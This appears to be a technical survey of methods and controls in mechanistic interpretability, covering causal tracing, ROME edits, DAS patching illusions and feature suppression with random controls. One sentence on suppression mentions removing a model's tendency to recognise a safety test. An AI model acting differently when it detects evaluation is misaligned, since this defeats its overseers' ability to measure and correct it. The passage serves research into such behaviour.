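*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* found that circuits changed greatly with slightly different data or settings, and recommends repeating the analysis on resampled data to measure how stable they are. But resampling won't reveal a difference between the two sentence orders if every sample contains them in equal numbers, because the average will stay close to 1.5 and look stable.

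### Locating and editing facts

The best-known dispute about patching concerns where language models store facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the subject's name, and restored one internal state at a time to see whether the model would again answer "Seattle".

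Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points (the total effect). Restoring only the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Near this position, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. When the researchers held the MLPs at their corrupted values, restoring states in the lowest layers no longer helped. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

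To test this, they edited the weights of one middle-layer MLP with a method called ROME. It treats a weight matrix W as a memory that turns a key k, representing the subject, into a value v, representing what the model recalls about it. To insert a new fact, ROME finds a value that makes the model give the new answer and then adds a simple matrix Δ such that

(W + Δ)k = v

while disturbing other memories as little as possible. On a test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Meng and colleagues took the success of these edits as confirmation that middle-layer MLPs have an important role in storing facts.

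A successful edit in one place doesn't show that edits elsewhere would fail. If causal tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already completed correctly. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there, measured by how far the edit raised the probability of a false answer.

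Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. Averaging over facts had also hidden large differences between them, since tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the layers researchers usually edit.

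ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain and makes an improvement of only 0.1 points less striking. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. There, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 points. One of the better results for tracing came from an artificial task in which the edit had to make the model answer correctly despite noise in the subject's name, as in causal tracing.

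Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows which states carry information about a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change to the weights can override that information. They still credit tracing with revealing the role of MLPs at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact, which fits the success of edits at many layers. Still, the result from Hase and colleagues undermines the use of successful edits as evidence that tracing found the right layer for a fact.

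Later work has also weakened the claim about location. The peak in the middle layers is much lower when researchers replace the subject instead of adding noise. Meng and colleagues also restored several neighbouring MLPs together for part of their analysis. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak from this joint patching was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects, and that the single-layer peak was fairly weak. The joint result may reflect layers working together, but it doesn't show that any one of them stores the fact.

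*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* offers an explanation for the mismatch between tracing and editing. Changing a state along one direction can activate a pathway that is normally dormant, and the paper shows that ROME's edits are related to this effect. So an edit could succeed at a layer that contributes little when the model recalls the original fact.

### Can a copied state transfer a computation?

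A head might pass several of these tests without carrying the computation that researchers attribute to it. Quirke (2026) examined this in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The tasks included arithmetic, comparisons, and date and time calculations.

Ablating five selected heads in Qwen lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on adding and subtracting times, and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of task. Restoring the leading head's normal activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. A simple classifier could also read information about the task from the selected heads. In many papers, this would count as good evidence that the leading head helps to select the operation.

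Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but a matched control that copied between prompts for the same operation produced a rise of 1.338. Scores for unrelated answers in the same format rose too. The copied activation had transferred something broad about the prompt, and the apparent transfer of addition was an artifact of looking only at the addition answer.

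Other controls used prompts with the same answer but a different computation, or random changes of the same size. In the main comparison, eight heads and groups of heads passed the restoration test, but none transferred the computation cleanly. Three had broad effects like the one described above, and the other five had almost no effect or moved the answer the wrong way.

These failures are informative only if the method can detect a transfer when there is one. Quirke therefore inserted a known function vector into Qwen prompts that did not specify the task, which raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80%. In a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract, one of three training runs developed a compact state for the operation. Changing that state switched the operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control.

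In the failed transfers, the prompt explicitly asked for a different operation and the copied state came from attention heads in a full-sized model. Neither success met both conditions. The function vector never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite. The full set of controls also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The failures are good reason to doubt that these heads carry a reusable operation, but the method might have missed one, and other components might carry it.

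## Can a search for causal directions create the effect it reports?

Quirke copied the entire output of attention heads, which transfers all the information the heads carried. A network may store a variable along one direction that cuts across many neurons, so researchers also patch single directions. They seldom know in advance which direction to use, and often train one so that patching it produces the output they expect. The patch may then succeed more because of this training than because of how the network works.

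### Patching along one direction

Let h be an activation in the base run, and let Δ be the source run's activation at the same place minus h. For a direction d of length 1, patching along d replaces h with

h + d(d·Δ)

The dot product d·Δ is the distance between the two runs along d. The patch moves h that far along d and changes nothing perpendicular to d. Suppose the base activation h is (2, 1), the source activation is (6, 3), and d weights both numbers equally. The patched activation is (5, 4). Its two numbers add up to 9, as in the source run, and differ by 1, as in the base run.

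Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns d from a proposed algorithm. For the Mary-and-John task, the algorithm might work out whether the repeated name comes first or second, then output the name in the other position. If a researcher replaces the value of this position variable with its value from another sentence, the algorithm determines which name the network should output. DAS rotates the activation, replaces one or more of the rotated coordinates with those from the run on the other sentence, and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation to make the patched network output that name, while the network's weights stay fixed. Replacing a single coordinate is the same as patching along a single direction.

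The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patched runs whose output matches the algorithm's prediction. An intermediate IIA is hard to interpret. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to evaluate statements of the form "(A and B) or C". DAS found an early location that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. The match was good mainly when "A and B" was false. The answer is then C, so a direction that tracked only C would look like one that tracked the answer.

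### A pathway that is normally silent

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, shows how a direction can pass this kind of test without carrying the variable. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden neurons with values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second neuron plus the third.

The first neuron is disconnected, because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, because it would affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries x to the output. The table shows the results of patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

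| Patched direction | Hidden neurons after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

For the mixed direction, d is (1, 1, 0)/√2 and Δ is (4, 0, 4), so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). Along d, the runs differ only because of the disconnected neuron, but the patch also adds 2 to the dormant second neuron, which is zero for every input to this network. The output doubles that 2 and rises by 4, exactly as if the patch had replaced x.

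### The same effect in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the Mary-and-John task. The S-Inhibition Heads' signal to the Name Mover Heads depends mainly on whether the repeated name comes first or second. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the two groups of heads. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction inside this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They tested both directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

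They measured the average share of the logit difference that a patch removes. If the logit difference is 4.0 in the intact network and 2.0 in the patched one, the share is 50%. A share above 100% means that the patched network gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, which is the intended effect. A negative share means that the patch increased the logit difference in favor of the right name.

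| What they copied | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't affect the output. Removing the part of the learned direction that lies in those dimensions eliminated most of its effect. That part also distinguished the two name orders much better than the rest of the direction did, as in the three-neuron network. Every part of the residual stream can affect some later component, so for the direction learned there, the researchers instead removed the part that the three Name Mover Heads don't read, which made little difference.

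In another test, Makelov and colleagues generated a random MLP, trained a direction on its activations, patched along that direction, and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. This direction reduced the logit difference even more than the original one. An MLP can therefore produce the effect without having learned anything, as long as it receives the position signal and can write to the direction that later heads read. They expect the same of most MLPs between two communicating components. If so, successful patches of this kind would be easy to find and would be poor evidence of where a computation happens.

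### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In their view, such effects are facts about distributed representations, and a good method should find them. They also argue that removing the disconnected part of a direction is a bad test, because even the third neuron in the three-neuron network would fail it.

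The third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the second vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so 20% of the original effect remains. The mixed direction keeps 40% by the same calculation, so the wrong direction seems to do better on the test.

But this calculation uses shortened vectors. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45, and because d appears twice in the patching formula, the effect shrinks with the square of the length. Makelov and colleagues rescaled the remaining part to length 1. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would increase the loss, but with these weights it removes the loss completely. After rescaling, both directions become (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along either gives an output of 5.

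The three-neuron network therefore can't show whether the test is sound. Only one dimension of its activations affects the output, so the third neuron and the mixed direction are identical after rescaling. The MLP in GPT-2 small has 768 such dimensions, and the direction found there still failed after rescaling. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that whether a direction counts as dormant depends on the choice of units. If the three hidden neurons are rotated, the network computes the same function, but the mixed direction plays the third neuron's original role. A similar change of units in GPT-2 small would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which they consider a worse description because different components have different functions.

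Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Since the model does the task with about 91.6% accuracy, they read this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that one component among several can matter without changing the answer by itself. Both points about measurement are reasonable, but neither makes the direction good evidence that this MLP handles name position. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they also concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position.

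Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts to make GPT-2 XL give a different landmark's location, then tested each direction on the same pair. Such a direction may not work for any other facts, and "return the source's answer" is a trivial algorithm to confirm. The Mary-and-John experiment doesn't have this problem because it used new sentences for testing.

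The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS and co-wrote the reply, is also an author of the published version of the original paper. The patch changes the output, so it shows something the network can be made to do. The random MLP result is good evidence against the further claim that the network had learned to use this direction for the task.

### When a part does more than the whole

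The residual-stream direction passed the tests, but it removed 140.7% of the logit difference, more than the 123.6% removed by copying the whole residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole activation.

Let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. To first order, meaning that the output changes in proportion to the activation, patching along d has the effect

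(w·d)(d·Δ)

The movements along a full set of perpendicular directions, as many as the activation has numbers, add up to Δ, so their effects add up to w·Δ, the effect of whole-state patching. If one direction has an effect of 3.0 and the whole has an effect of 1.0, the remaining directions must have a combined effect of −2.0. The larger effect means that the rest of the change would have moved the output back, not that the direction isolates the variable more cleanly.

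In a two-dimensional example from the paper, the input changes the activation by Δ = (1, 0) and the output's gradient is w = (1, 1). Whole-state patching has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than whole-state patching because it also moves the activation by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which the input never changes. If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, whole-state patching has no effect, but the new halfway direction has an effect of 0.5 through the dormant pathway.

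When all the inputs share one gradient direction, the largest effect that a single direction can have, as a multiple of the whole-state effect, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between that gradient and the average change in the activation. At 45° this gives the 1.207 of the example. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° in the last state before the output, which allows an effect about 3.3 times that of the whole.

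Training usually finds such directions because of the loss it minimizes. DAS normally uses cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, even after the patch has moved the output further than the source input would. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on the last state in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Copying this whole state, like copying a whole layer, has exactly the total effect of changing the input. The effect of the DAS patch exceeded that total in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total. On one film-review task, the patch had 3.0 times the total effect in a small Qwen model.

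They then changed only the loss, to a squared error that is smallest when the patch's effect equals the total effect. After training from the same starting directions, the patch's effect was a median of 3.0% away from the total. This comparison shows that the size of the effect depended largely on the objective. The close match doesn't show that the new direction represents the variable, because the direction was trained to produce that match.

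Another possible explanation is that a second feature in the whole state counteracted the first. For example, some agreement tasks replaced "minister" with "senators", which changes the noun as well as its number. But when the researchers changed only the number, DAS still exceeded the total in all 84 combinations of model and task. Testing on new sentences didn't reliably remove the excess either. It would expose a direction that memorised particular names, but the excess can come from a movement that all sentences share.

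The researchers also compared DAS with whole-state patching at individual words and layers of six smaller models. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, DAS had an effect but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect. Training DAS to match the total effect, using squared error, didn't solve the problem here because a single word at one layer normally carries only part of that total. Training it to match the whole-state patching effect at the same place removed most of the excess.

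These comparisons also affect how to read published scores. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 language tasks, the median score of DAS is 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching, depending on model size. But DAS was more selective than whole-state patching on the median task in only two of nine model sizes. CausalGym measures selectivity with a control task, as Hewitt and Liang did for probes. An earlier paper reported a sentiment direction with 109.8% of the possible effect. Rerunning its code gave 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so it isn't clear that the direction's effect exceeds 100%.

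### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect beside the effect of whole-state patching at the same place:

1. Measure the whole-state effect, with its uncertainty. Since a word may matter only in combination with others, also measure what it adds when patched together with another part of the sentence, and use the larger figure.
2. Report the learned effect divided by the whole-state effect. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the training objective chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the network.
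3. If the learned direction has an effect but the whole state has none that is clearly above zero, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

The table applies this to the small Qwen model on the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". Effects are given as multiples of the total effect of changing the input.

| Place | Whole state | Learned direction | Ratio |
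|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 8.5 |
| "I", layer 16 | About 0 | 0.05 | – |
| Last state before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

They also recommend repeating the patch with all later attention patterns held at their values from the base run. At "cherished", this reduced the learned effect from 0.86 to 0.09. The direction had worked mostly by changing how much later positions attended to other words, including "cherished" itself. Holding the attention patterns fixed made no difference at the last state, where no attention follows.

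The check compares measured effects, so it doesn't depend on the first-order approximation. This matters inside the network, where DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 places, mostly through attention. But the check covers only the size of an effect, so the mixed direction in the three-neuron network would pass, because its effect exactly equals that of the whole state (a ratio of 1). The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 small has a ratio of about 1.14, although it has good independent support. A whole-state effect can also be near zero because two real contributions cancel. Makelov and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely to be common, but whole-state patching alone can't rule it out.

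### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS can only rotate an activation, which is a linear operation. Causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, allows any invertible map, so a researcher can convert the activation into new coordinates, swap some of them, and convert back. A nonlinear map would help if a network stored a variable along a curve instead of a straight line.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test uninformative. Under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some map matches the two perfectly. The assumptions include that different inputs produce different activations and that suitable activations exist for every possible output. A flexible enough map can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Roughly, it identifies the inputs from their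 activations, works out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and chooses an activation that makes the network give that answer.

The proof shows only that such maps exist, but training also produced them. On the Mary-and-John task, nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained models in the Pythia family, which can't do the task. IIA exceeded 80% in small random networks on a task about whether pairs of objects are equal. Earlier work with linear maps had found that the first layer of trained networks matched the algorithm for this task most easily, but this pattern disappeared with more powerful maps.

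Allowing only linear maps is the obvious remedy, but it makes a low score ambiguous, because the network might lack the variable or might store it in a nonlinear form. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found nonlinear representations, and they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Linear maps can also inflate effects. Every excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured came from a linear map, usually with just one direction.

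As Pythia models trained, simpler maps became enough to reach a perfect score. This suggests that comparing the IIA of trained and random networks, using maps of equal complexity, would be more informative than reporting a perfect score alone. As in the null-model test for probes, a higher score for the trained network would show that training made the algorithm easier to find, but not that the network uses it.

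### Activations the network never produces

The dormant pathway works only because the patch creates an activation that no input produces. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that interventions commonly create such activations. For example, if all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, a patch that combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They tested three methods on language models: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and a version of DAS. All three moved activations further from the natural distribution than ordinary variation would.

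Some of these shifts are harmless. If the next layer's output doesn't depend on a direction, moving along that direction can't change the output. If later layers respond only to whether a number is positive or negative, an unusual positive value has the same effect as a typical one. But whether a shift is harmless depends on the claim being tested, because a shift that doesn't change the final answer may still invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer.

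A harmful shift can produce the expected answer through a hidden pathway. In an example from the paper, a small network assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. One of them computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One of the network's three units is zero for all four, because the other two identify class A. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the first unit to 0.5 and leaves the other two at zero. The network switches to class A, as the researcher predicted, but through a unit that neither class normally activates.

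A patch can also have side effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the example, a separate signal can push the network towards a third class, C. Normally the signal must exceed 1, but after the patch 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only weaker signals would miss this side effect.

To keep patched activations realistic, Grant and colleagues added a term to the DAS loss that penalises the distance between a patched activation and the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the shift away from natural activations without lowering IIA. On artificial data, a variant of the penalty helped the learned directions work on classes left out of training.

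Staying close to natural activations makes it less likely that a patch will activate a hidden pathway, but doesn't rule it out. The movement d(d·Δ) is never longer than Δ, so a patch along one direction never moves an activation further than the source run would. In the three-neuron network, such a patch moves the activation half as far and still activates the dormant neuron. Grant and colleagues have no general rule for identifying harmful shifts. They recommend measuring how far an intervention moves activations and testing it in several contexts.

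## Does suppressing a feature change only the behaviour it is named for?

Researchers suppress a feature by subtracting its direction from a network's activations. They do this to learn what the feature does, or to remove an unwanted behaviour such as repeating private data or recognising a safety test. If the behaviour becomes rarer, that alone does not show that the feature was responsible, because most behaviours depend on many parts of the network working normally, and any large enough disturbance can break them.

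Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that was most active on sentences like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" while adding different amounts of the feature's direction to the model's activations, which had an average length of about 1,577.

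| Amount added | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer whether the researchers subtracted the direction or added it. At −1,000, the rate fell to 3.1%, and someone who tried only that setting would have taken the drop as confirmation of the label. At +500, the model often talked about contemplation and introspection instead, though most of these answers were repetitive.

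### Two comparisons

To show that suppressing a feature is selective, researchers need to compare its effect on the named behaviour with that of matched controls, and measure its effect on other behaviours. Suppose they suppress a feature labelled "capital cities" and get these hypothetical results.

| Run | Naming capitals | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 90% | 80% |
| Feature suppressed | 30% | 78% |
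| Matched control directions | 86% | 79% |

These results support the feature's label. If the matched controls had also lowered the score for capitals to 30%, the size of the disturbance would be enough to explain the fall. If suppressing the feature had also lowered the arithmetic score to 25%, the feature would matter for more than capitals.

Both comparisons are needed. Some behaviours are easier to disturb than others, so suppressing almost any direction might reduce the target behaviour without affecting the rest. The opposite can also happen. Huang found five heads that mattered more than random ones but could not show that they were specific to one task.

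### Choosing a fair control direction

Control directions differ in how much they rule out. The table lists them from the least strict to the strictest.

| Control | What it rules out | What could still explain the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of any length | Almost any change would have the same effect | The size of the change |
| Random vector of matched length | Size alone explains the effect | The network may be more sensitive to directions it normally uses |
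| Other features from the same dictionary, at matched length | Any direction the autoencoder learned would do the same | The controls may carry less relevant content |
| Features for unrelated or rival concepts, at matched length | Removing any comparable concept would do the same | The feature may also serve other behaviours |

Matching the length takes some care because a feature's strength varies from token to token. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, suppressed a feature with strength z and direction w by replacing each activation h with

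h − 2zw

Subtracting zw once would remove the feature's contribution, so subtracting it twice reverses the contribution. For the control, they used

h − 2‖zw‖r

where r is a random direction of length 1. The control therefore changes each token's activation by the same amount as the suppression does. They also kept r the same for every token in a run, because the feature's direction is the same for every token.

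A random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions is nearly perpendicular to most directions the network uses. Changing the activation along it may have little effect on later layers, which would make the tested feature look special. It may also create an unnatural activation and do more damage than changing a feature would. Using directions from the same dictionary reduces both problems. These directions serve a different purpose from the random dictionaries Korznikov and colleagues used to test autoencoders.

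Comparing a feature with a single random direction is not enough, however strict the type of control. Under the null-model test's formula, a feature that beats its only control has a p-value of 1/2. It would have to beat about 20 controls to pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered a model towards stories with more social events, using one fixed random vector as a control. Generating 100 stories with this vector measures its effect more precisely, but doesn't show how much the effects of other random vectors would differ. Another useful check is that, at high strengths, adding the steering direction made social events more common and subtracting it made them rarer. General damage to the model would be unlikely to cause both changes.

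### Suppressing private data

Lee and colleagues used these controls to test a proposed privacy defence. They fine-tuned three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on invented medical notes that ended with a patient's name, ID number, phone number and email address. They trained SAEs at three layers of each model, which gave 36 combinations of model, layer and type of data. For each combination, they chose the feature whose suppression most reduced the log-probability of the private text, then tested it on other patients.

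In 17 of the 36 cases, suppression lowered the average log-probability by at least 0.3, which would usually count as success. Lee and colleagues also required the correct tokens to fall in the model's ranking of possible tokens, and both effects had to be at least five times as large as those of random directions of the same length. Only one case passed, and three would have passed if the effects had needed to be only twice as large.

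They then compared four of the features for names with 20 other directions from the same dictionary. The table shows the change in log-probability.

| Model and layer | Chosen feature | Average of 20 controls | Controls with a stronger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.007 | 0 |
| Qwen, layer 18 | −1.38 | −1.04 | 2 |
| Llama, layer 8 | −4.57 | −6.60 | 14 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | −2.80 | −9.10 | 20 |

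The feature at layer 16 of Llama had the smallest effect of the four, but it was the only one whose effect was larger than those of all its controls. Ranking the features by the size of the fall would have put the one at layer 8 first, though it had a smaller effect than most of the other directions from its dictionary. The chosen features should have had an advantage, because the researchers had searched for the strongest candidates and picked the controls at random.

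At layer 8, the conclusion depended on the type of control. The chosen feature had 2.3 times the effect of random vectors, but 14 of the 20 dictionary directions had a larger effect than the feature. Using only one dictionary direction as the control would also have been unreliable, because six of the 20 had a smaller effect, so a random draw would have made the feature look stronger 30% of the time. In Qwen, a single draw would have made it look stronger 90% of the time, although two of the 20 controls had a larger effect, which gives a p-value of 3/21, or about 0.14.

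The results were similar for other behaviours. Suppressing the feature at layer 16 of Llama changed accuracy on three sets of medical and general exam questions by at most one percentage point, while suppressing the features in Qwen and Gemma lowered it by 12 to 34 points. But suppression acts only where a feature is active, and the Llama feature may have been inactive on the exam questions. Names that aren't private, such as those of public figures, would be a stricter control because they are more likely to rely on the same mechanisms as the target behaviour.

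Gemma also provides a real example of a behaviour that is easy to disturb. At layer 20, the search selected the same feature for all four types of data. Suppressing it lowered the log-probability of names by 2.80 and of the other types by 0.31 to 0.47. Random vectors also affected names most, lowering them by 7.5 and the other types by 1.6 to 3.6, so the larger drop for names is not good evidence that the feature is mainly for names.

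In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues chose features by how often they were active just before the private text. They found 146 of 150 features indistinguishable from random directions, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. They divided the memorisation that remained after ablating a feature by the amount that remained after ablating a random direction, so two ablations that did nothing would have a ratio of 1. If ablating the feature removed 40% of the memorisation and ablating the random direction removed none, the ratio would be 0.6, which they would still count as indistinguishable.

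### Suppressing one answer and producing another

Making a model stop giving an answer is much easier than making it give a particular new one. Birardi and Paulo (2026) measured the difference in Gemma-2-2B in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. An attribution graph maps how a model's features influence one another and the output. For prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they sorted the graph's features into labelled groups, such as "Texas" or "Say (Austin)".

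The researchers tried to replace one state with another by suppressing the feature groups for the original state and amplifying those for the new one. They did the same for book authors, company founders and painters. For comparison, they used random sets of features from outside the labelled groups, with the same number of features in each layer.

| Subject | Original answer lost: labelled | Original answer lost: random | New answer given: labelled | New answer given: random |
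|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Authors | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Founders | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Painters | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0% |

Interventions on random features removed the original answer almost as often as interventions on labelled ones for state capitals, and more often for the other three subjects. Birardi and Paulo attribute this to suppression, which can break an answer whatever the features represent. But every intervention also amplified other features by a factor of 20, which may have caused much of the disruption.

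The labelled features were better than random sets at producing the intended new answer. This is stronger evidence for the labels than the loss of the old answer, because random damage seldom produces the intended one. When Birardi and Paulo searched for the best combination of groups and strength for each pair of states, the success rate rose from 31.4% to 72.8%. They report only 0.7% for random sets after a similar search, which is hard to reconcile with 4.6% before it, since the best of several attempts can't succeed less often than the average attempt.

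A fair control also needs as many attempts as the method it tests. In an experiment with Texas as the target, Birardi and Paulo amplified the 200 features with the most influence on the answer. This control worked for 82% of the other states when they could try subsets chosen by label, but for only 2% when they used all 200 features together. The earlier version used labels, which the control was meant to do without, and the later version had fewer attempts. Trying the same number of random subsets would help show how much of the difference came from the labels.

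### Effects that beat their controls

Some suppression results hold up against demanding controls. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B passages in 20 languages and asked it different questions about the same text. The model had to name the language, give the symbol that a table in the prompt paired with that language, or, as a control, say whether the passage contained a question mark.

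Mazaheri replaced the model's state at layer 39 with its average over other prompts of the same kind. Accuracy at naming the language fell from 0.98 to 0.38, while accuracy on the control question rose by 0.08. Zeroing the MLP at the same layer lowered accuracy on the control question by 0.22 and left the other two unchanged, which shows that the control question can be disrupted at that layer.

This shows a selective effect at one place in the network, but the ablated state may contain many features. The ablation also did not remove all use of the language, because accuracy on the symbol question, which also requires the language, fell by only 0.12.

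Mazaheri therefore also tested individual directions. Copying the state from a passage in another language often made the model choose that language's symbol. Removing the copied language's direction from this state reduced how often this happened by 11 to 19 percentage points at layer 39. Removing an equally large random component changed the rate by about one point at most. Removing other languages' directions changed it by less than two points on average, and by about four at most for any one language.

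The other languages are a strict control because their directions have an average cosine similarity of 0.50, so removing one also removes part of the others. The result is good evidence that the direction carries information about a particular language. But at least half of the effect remained after its removal, so other parts of the state must also contribute.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that suppressing three features together could damage answers to ordinary requests, even though suppressing any one of them at moderate strength did not. The features had labels related to philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. With all three suppressed, some recipes and tyre-changing instructions became templates filled with meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+".

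To compare this with random directions, the researchers had to account for the length of the combined vector. Three perpendicular vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length √3, or about 1.73. These three pointed in slightly similar directions, so their sum had a length of 1.91, and subtracting 500 times that sum was a change of size 955. The researchers compared it with random changes of size 1,000.

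The meaningless codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers after joint suppression and in 6 of 2,400 with 50 random directions. The researchers also built five sets of three unrelated features that were active on ordinary text, matching the length of their sums. None of the 360 answers produced with these sets contained the codes.

The detector looked for codes like those in the joint answers, so it may have favoured the joint condition. A similar experiment on Gemma used a more general measure of repetitive or broken text. Amplifying three features together broke 58.3% of answers to ordinary requests, while random directions of equal size broke 1.7%.

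These experiments show that size alone doesn't explain the damage, but they don show that suppression is selective, because suppressing features named for introspection also disrupted recipes. The original three features caused an unusual kind of damage, but they didn't cause damage unusually often. In Qwen, suppressing the five unrelated control sets produced repetitive or broken text in 8% to 54% of answers, compared with 4% for the original three features.

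### Removing skills from a robot

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, studied selectivity in networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They changed the network's weights instead of its activations. For each of ten simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer, they trained a specialist and subtracted its starting weights from its final ones. They then subtracted a multiple of this difference from a network that could do all ten tasks:

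θ_edited = θ_all − α(θ_specialist − θ_start)

With α = 1, the success rates of five skills fell to 15% or less, while the other skills kept an average of 57.8% of their normal success rate. Three skills resisted removal, and removing either of the remaining two made the robot fail at nearly everything.

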